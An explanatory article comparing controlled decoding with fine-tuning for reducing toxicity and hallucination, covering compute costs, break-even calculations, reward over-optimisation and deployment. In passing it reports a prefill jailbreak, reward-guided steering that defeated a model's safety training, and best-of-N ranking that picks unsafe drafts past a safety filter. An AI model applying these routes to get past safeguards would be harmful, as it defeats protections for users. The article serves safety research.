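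The experiment did not include controlled decoding, which would face a related problem because its scorer also has to recognise toxic text in each language. A scorer trained only on English comments could miss Hindi insults, although using it would not damage the model's weights.

### Training against hallucination

Fine-tuning has one clear use against hallucination, which is to teach a model when to say "I don't know". The central rule of controlled decoding can in principle do the same. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining scores 0. When the model has a 30% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of −0.4. If the model originally abstains 5% of the time, the rule with λ = 10 raises this to 74%. When the chance of being right is 90%, the expected score from answering is 0.8, and the same rule almost eliminates abstention.

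The difficulty for both controlled decoding and fine-tuning is recognizing when the model's knowledge is reliable. The scorer or the fine-tuned model has to learn this from questions with known answers.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts it did not already know. The model learned these more slowly than familiar facts, and as it learned them, it became more likely to hallucinate. One possible explanation is that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for. Controlled decoding avoids this risk because it does not change the weights, but it cannot teach the model new facts.

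Training a model to use supplied documents seems to bring larger gains than controlled decoding. In Shi and colleagues' tests, FLAN-T5 without controlled decoding answered far more questions correctly from a document than the larger LLaMA 30B did with context-aware decoding. However, FLAN-T5 had an advantage because it had already been trained on the same questions.

Training is also the most likely reason for the recent fall in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Models cannot search the web during that test, and changing the temperature usually has too small an effect to explain such a large fall. Developers may also be checking several hidden drafts of each answer, which outsiders could not distinguish from better training.

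## What does controlled decoding cost, and where is it used?

A developer fine-tunes a model once, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Controlled decoding adds computation to every answer, from about 14% for the method that adds the least to more than 300 times for one that generates possible endings at every step. Fine-tuning is therefore better suited to heavy use with one fixed rule, and controlled decoding to light use or rules that change often. Either can fail if it optimises too strongly for an imperfect score.

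### Time per answer

Liu and colleagues timed the early methods on a single graphics card (GPU) as they generated continuations of up to 20 tokens. GPT-2 alone took 0.094 seconds, while PPLM took 25.39 seconds because it computes gradients several times per token. Yidou-Weng and colleagues made a similar comparison, including LTLA, their method of predicting endings with a hidden Markov model. The table shows each method's time relative to the uncontrolled model.

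| Method | Liu and colleagues | Yidou-Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LTLA | not tested | 1.14 |
| DExperts | 2.0 to 3.6 | 2 to 3 |
| GeDi | 2.9 | 2 to 3 |
| PPLM | 270 | 40 |

Xu and colleagues found that PPLM was only 7.7 times slower than GPT-2 Large. The three tests probably differed in model size, hardware and the number of gradient updates per token, so the slowdown measured in one paper is a poor guide to the slowdown in another set-up.

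A small helper model adds less time. When Xu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with a toxic version of GPT-2 Small, generation took 40% longer. Running the helpers in parallel also reduces the delay. *G2* (2025), which aims to make output more varied, adds two guides to the main model. It took about 2.5 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary sampling when the three ran in turn, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as long when they ran in parallel. The parallel version does the same computation in less time, so it needs more hardware at once.

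### Drafts and the wait for the first words

Best-of-K generates K times as much text. If the drafts run in parallel, the answer need not take much longer to finish, but the user sees nothing until every draft is complete. The table assumes a 512-token answer, a speed of 50 tokens per second and no delay for scoring or reading the prompt.

| Method | Tokens written | Wait for first words |
|---|---|---|
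| One answer | 512 | 0.02 seconds |
| Best of 6 | 3,072 | 10.2 seconds |
| Best of 50 | 25,600 | 10.2 seconds |
| Blockwise, K = 6, blocks of 32 tokens | 3,072 | 0.64 seconds |

When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long answers, blockwise control with six candidates did about as well as best-of-50. In this example, blockwise control would save 88% of the tokens and more than nine seconds of waiting. The saving depends on a good prefix scorer.

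Drafts from reasoning models take many more tokens. If a model writes 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens before a 512-token answer, four complete drafts take about 22,000 tokens. Writing the reasoning once and drafting only the answer four times takes about 7,000, but a factual mistake in the reasoning will probably appear in all four answers. This shortcut is therefore better suited to reducing toxicity than hallucination. Steering the hidden reasoning is also risky, because a scorer trained on ordinary answers might penalise a passage that quotes an insult while reasoning about how to respond to it.

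Checking facts costs more than detecting insults. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the web searches needed to judge ten replies cost around $0.11. At that rate, the searches to check four drafts of each answer would cost over 4 cents, plus the cost of running the model that reads the results.

### Decoding methods also need training

Controlled decoding usually requires training the scorer first. Lu and colleagues report how long two methods took on one A100, a data-centre GPU. DExperts needed 23.5 hours to produce toxic versions of four models. UniDetox, their fine-tuning method, needed 2.5 hours to produce a single toxic model and 1.9 hours for fine-tuning. In that comparison, fine-tuning took less total time for any number of answers, because DExperts took about five times as long to set up and then slowed every answer.

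Other decoding methods take less time to prepare. Training LM-Steer, which learns a small adjustment to a model's word embeddings, took 2.7 hours for all four models. LTLA takes little compute to run but needs more preparation. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained its hidden Markov model on 10 million generated sequences of up to 32 tokens, equivalent to up to 625,000 answers of 512 tokens.

Each model may also need its own control strength. At the same setting, DExperts raised perplexity to 26 on OPT 6.7B and to 69 on GPT-2 XL, although both started at about 17.

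### A break-even calculation

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than controlled decoding after N answers, where

N = (F − S) / (c · (r − 1))

Let F be the GPU time needed for fine-tuning, S the GPU time needed to set up the decoder, c the GPU time for an ordinary answer, and r the ratio of a controlled answer's GPU time to an ordinary one's. Suppose that fine-tuning takes 500 GPU-hours including failed attempts, a scorer takes 20 GPU-hours, and an ordinary answer takes one GPU-second. Fine-tuning then needs 480 more GPU-hours of set-up (F − S), or 1,728,000 GPU-seconds.

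| Method | r | Break-even | At 1,000 answers a day | At a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTLA | 1.14 | 12.3 million answers | 34 years | 12 days |
| DExperts | 2.5 | 1.2 million | 3 years | 28 hours |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 576,000 | 19 months | 14 hours |
| Best of 50 | 50 | 35,000 | 5 weeks | 51 minutes |

The slowdowns of LTLA and DExperts come from tests on GPT-2, and the other inputs are invented. The calculation also assumes both approaches work equally well. Still, the range is so wide that a small organisation and a large chatbot company could reasonably make opposite choices. If a hundred customers each want a different rule, the cost of fine-tuning has to be recovered separately for each.

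*A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) suggests that extra computation per answer can sometimes let a smaller model replace a larger one, which may save resources.

### The case for rules that can change

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, argue that no fixed set of principles suits every user. Fine-tuning a separate model for each set is expensive, and a company may not want to share a reward model trained on confidential data. Their method, DeAL, accepts almost any scoring function, from a program that counts words to a reward model for harmlessness. It takes the k most probable next tokens, writes a short continuation after each, and picks the token with the highest value of

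ln P(text so far with the token) + λ · score of the continuation

With ten candidates and 32 tokens of look-ahead, DeAL generates up to 320 extra tokens for every token it keeps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and leave the problem to later work.

"DeAL: Decoding-time Alignment for Large Language Models" compared DeAL with reinforcement learning on Dolly-v2-3B, a small assistant from 2023, using the same reward model for both. Human annotators judged the answers.

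| Method | Harmless answers to malicious questions | Helpful answers to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 70% |
| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| Both | 93% | 70% |

All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so each test probably used about 30 prompts. DeAL's three-point lead on harmlessness could then come from a single answer. The gain from combining the two is also small in absolute terms, but it fits Mudgal and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning and controlled decoding work well together.

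The weights on different goals are easy to adjust. On MPT-7B, another 2023 assistant, moving all the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness raised helpful answers from 23% to 77% and cut harmless ones from 100% to 20%. But a single reward model trained on both goals achieved 67% and 100%, a better combination than any of the weightings tested.

DeAL also made MPT-7B more resistant to a simple attack that adds the opening words of a compliant reply to the prompt. Under this attack, the model gave harmless answers 20% of the time with a safety instruction and 73% with DeAL.

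Enforcing a rule during decoding can cause hallucination. Huang and colleagues tested this with Falcon 7B on news summaries limited to ten words. When only the prompt mentioned the limit, 16% of the summaries met it and 79% were faithful to the article. When only DeAL's score enforced it, 44% met the limit but only 48% were faithful. Without the limit in the prompt, the model's most probable tokens were those of a longer summary and rarely led to a good short one. With both the prompt and the score, 73% met the limit and 72% were faithful.

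### What hosted models allow

Anyone can apply these methods to a model with downloadable weights. They are harder to apply to a hosted model, because tokenwise control needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens at every step, and LTLA also needs the model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no provider gave full access to the logits. Some providers let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, but a fixed adjustment ignores context, much like vocabulary shifting, which did little to reduce GPT-2's toxicity.

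Some providers restrict even the temperature, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Customers can still request K answers and filter or rank them, but this costs K times as much.

Providers have a safety reason to withhold the probabilities, because customers could use them to steer a model towards toxic text as well as away from it. Huang and colleagues used the harmlessness reward to steer a fine-tuned version of Dolly towards harmful answers, and this defeated its safety training in all four examples they tried.

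### When a higher score means worse text

Searching harder for a high score also finds more of the scorer's mistakes. Suppose 99% of drafts have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, but the scorer rates them above everything else. Best-of-K then picks a worthless draft whenever there is one, so the average quality is

0.99^K · K / (K + 1)

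| Drafts (K) | Chance of a worthless pick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.59 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

The score rises at every step, although true quality peaks at nine or ten drafts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a peak the hacking threshold. Its theory also allows true quality to improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on how the scorer's errors relate to true quality, so a developer has to find the best K by testing against something more reliable than the scorer.

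In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied a system that rejects drafts a filter considers unsafe, then returns the remaining draft with the highest reward. They proved that even a very accurate filter can let unsafe text through if the unsafe drafts it misses tend to get the highest rewards. If these missed drafts make up a share ε of all output and outscore every safe draft, generating about 3/ε drafts gives a 95% chance of returning an unsafe one.

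The main experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and generated 256 drafts for each with the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filtered the drafts, one of two reward models ranked them, and a separate classifier checked whether the top-ranked draft was safe. With one draft per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 drafts, the share rose to 13.4% when the reward model Beaver ranked them but fell to 6.8% when Skywork did.

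The filter and drafts were the same in both cases, so the ranking caused the difference. At 256 drafts, only 1.6% of cases had no safe draft. In most of the other failures, a safe draft was available but an unsafe one scored higher. A system that returns the first draft to pass the filter avoids this second problem because it does not rank them. A toxicity filter followed by a quality ranking could fail in the same way, although these tests concerned harmful requests rather than toxicity, and the judging classifier also makes mistakes.

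### Remedies for over-optimisation

Limiting KL divergence may be too weak a remedy. Best-of-256 drifts at most 4.5 nats from the original model, yet in the example above that is enough to ruin the output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that adding a KL penalty to best-of-K helps little because best-of-K already stays fairly close to the original model unless K is enormous. It also cites evidence that averaging several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. Its own remedy is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, which a reward model is more likely to misjudge.

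Another approach reduces the influence of very high scores. The whole-answer rule of controlled decoding multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(λr), so a few extra points of reward can outweigh all other factors. Inference-Time Pessimism, a 2025 method discussed in *Best-of-Tails* (2026), instead makes the weight proportional to the reward above a cut-off. A draft four points above the cut-off gets four times the weight of a draft one point above it, compared with about 20 times under an exponential weight with λ = 1.

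Wachi and colleagues proved that a version of this cautious method limits the harm no matter how many drafts the model writes. That guarantee covers the worst case, and ordinary ranking can do better when the reward model is good. With Skywork and 256 drafts, the cautious method chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. The cautious method also cannot remove unsafe drafts that the filter has already let through.

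*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the single score with comparisons between pairs of drafts. It looks for a choice, possibly a random mixture of drafts, that does best against its strongest alternative. The method still depends on the accuracy of the model that compares the drafts. Its proven maximum shortfall is proportional to that model's error multiplied by a measure of how well the original model covers good answers.

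Fine-tuning has the same weakness. Wachi and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward eventually made the true reward fall. An overly aggressive decoder is easier to correct than a fine-tuned model, because K or λ can be lowered.

### What is known about deployment

Wachi and colleagues describe filtering and then ranking several drafts as a typical pipeline, but they name no commercial product that uses it. Public evidence of use is clearest for output classifiers. Meta has released Llama Guard and Google has released ShieldGemma to classify outputs, and Anthropic runs classifiers on some of its own models.

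*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that is close to controlled decoding. Its classifier is a prefix scorer that estimates at each token how harmful the complete answer will be, but the system uses this score to stop an answer rather than to choose better tokens. The system added 23.7% to the computation per answer. Anthropic introduced classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not target insults or false statements.

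Developers can also use best-of-K to produce training data. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuning on the results. Users then get part of the benefit of best-of-K even though the fine-tuned model generates only one answer per prompt.

Fine-tuning a model on the best of 20 drafts can take much less computation than generating 20 drafts for every answer. Twenty drafts for each of 100,000 training prompts come to 2 million drafts. Serving best-of-20 to users takes 19 extra drafts per answer, which would exceed that total after about 105,000 answers, though the fine-tuning itself also takes computation. In Meng and colleagues' tests, a model trained to imitate a decoding method did at least as well as the method itself, which suggests that fine-tuning need lose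 little of the benefit. However, the model also learns the scorer's mistakes, and nobody can then turn down the effect for a particular user.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have said whether their chatbots steer token probabilities away from toxic or unsupported text, or rank hidden drafts to avoid it. It is hard to tell from response times, because hidden reasoning also delays the first words.
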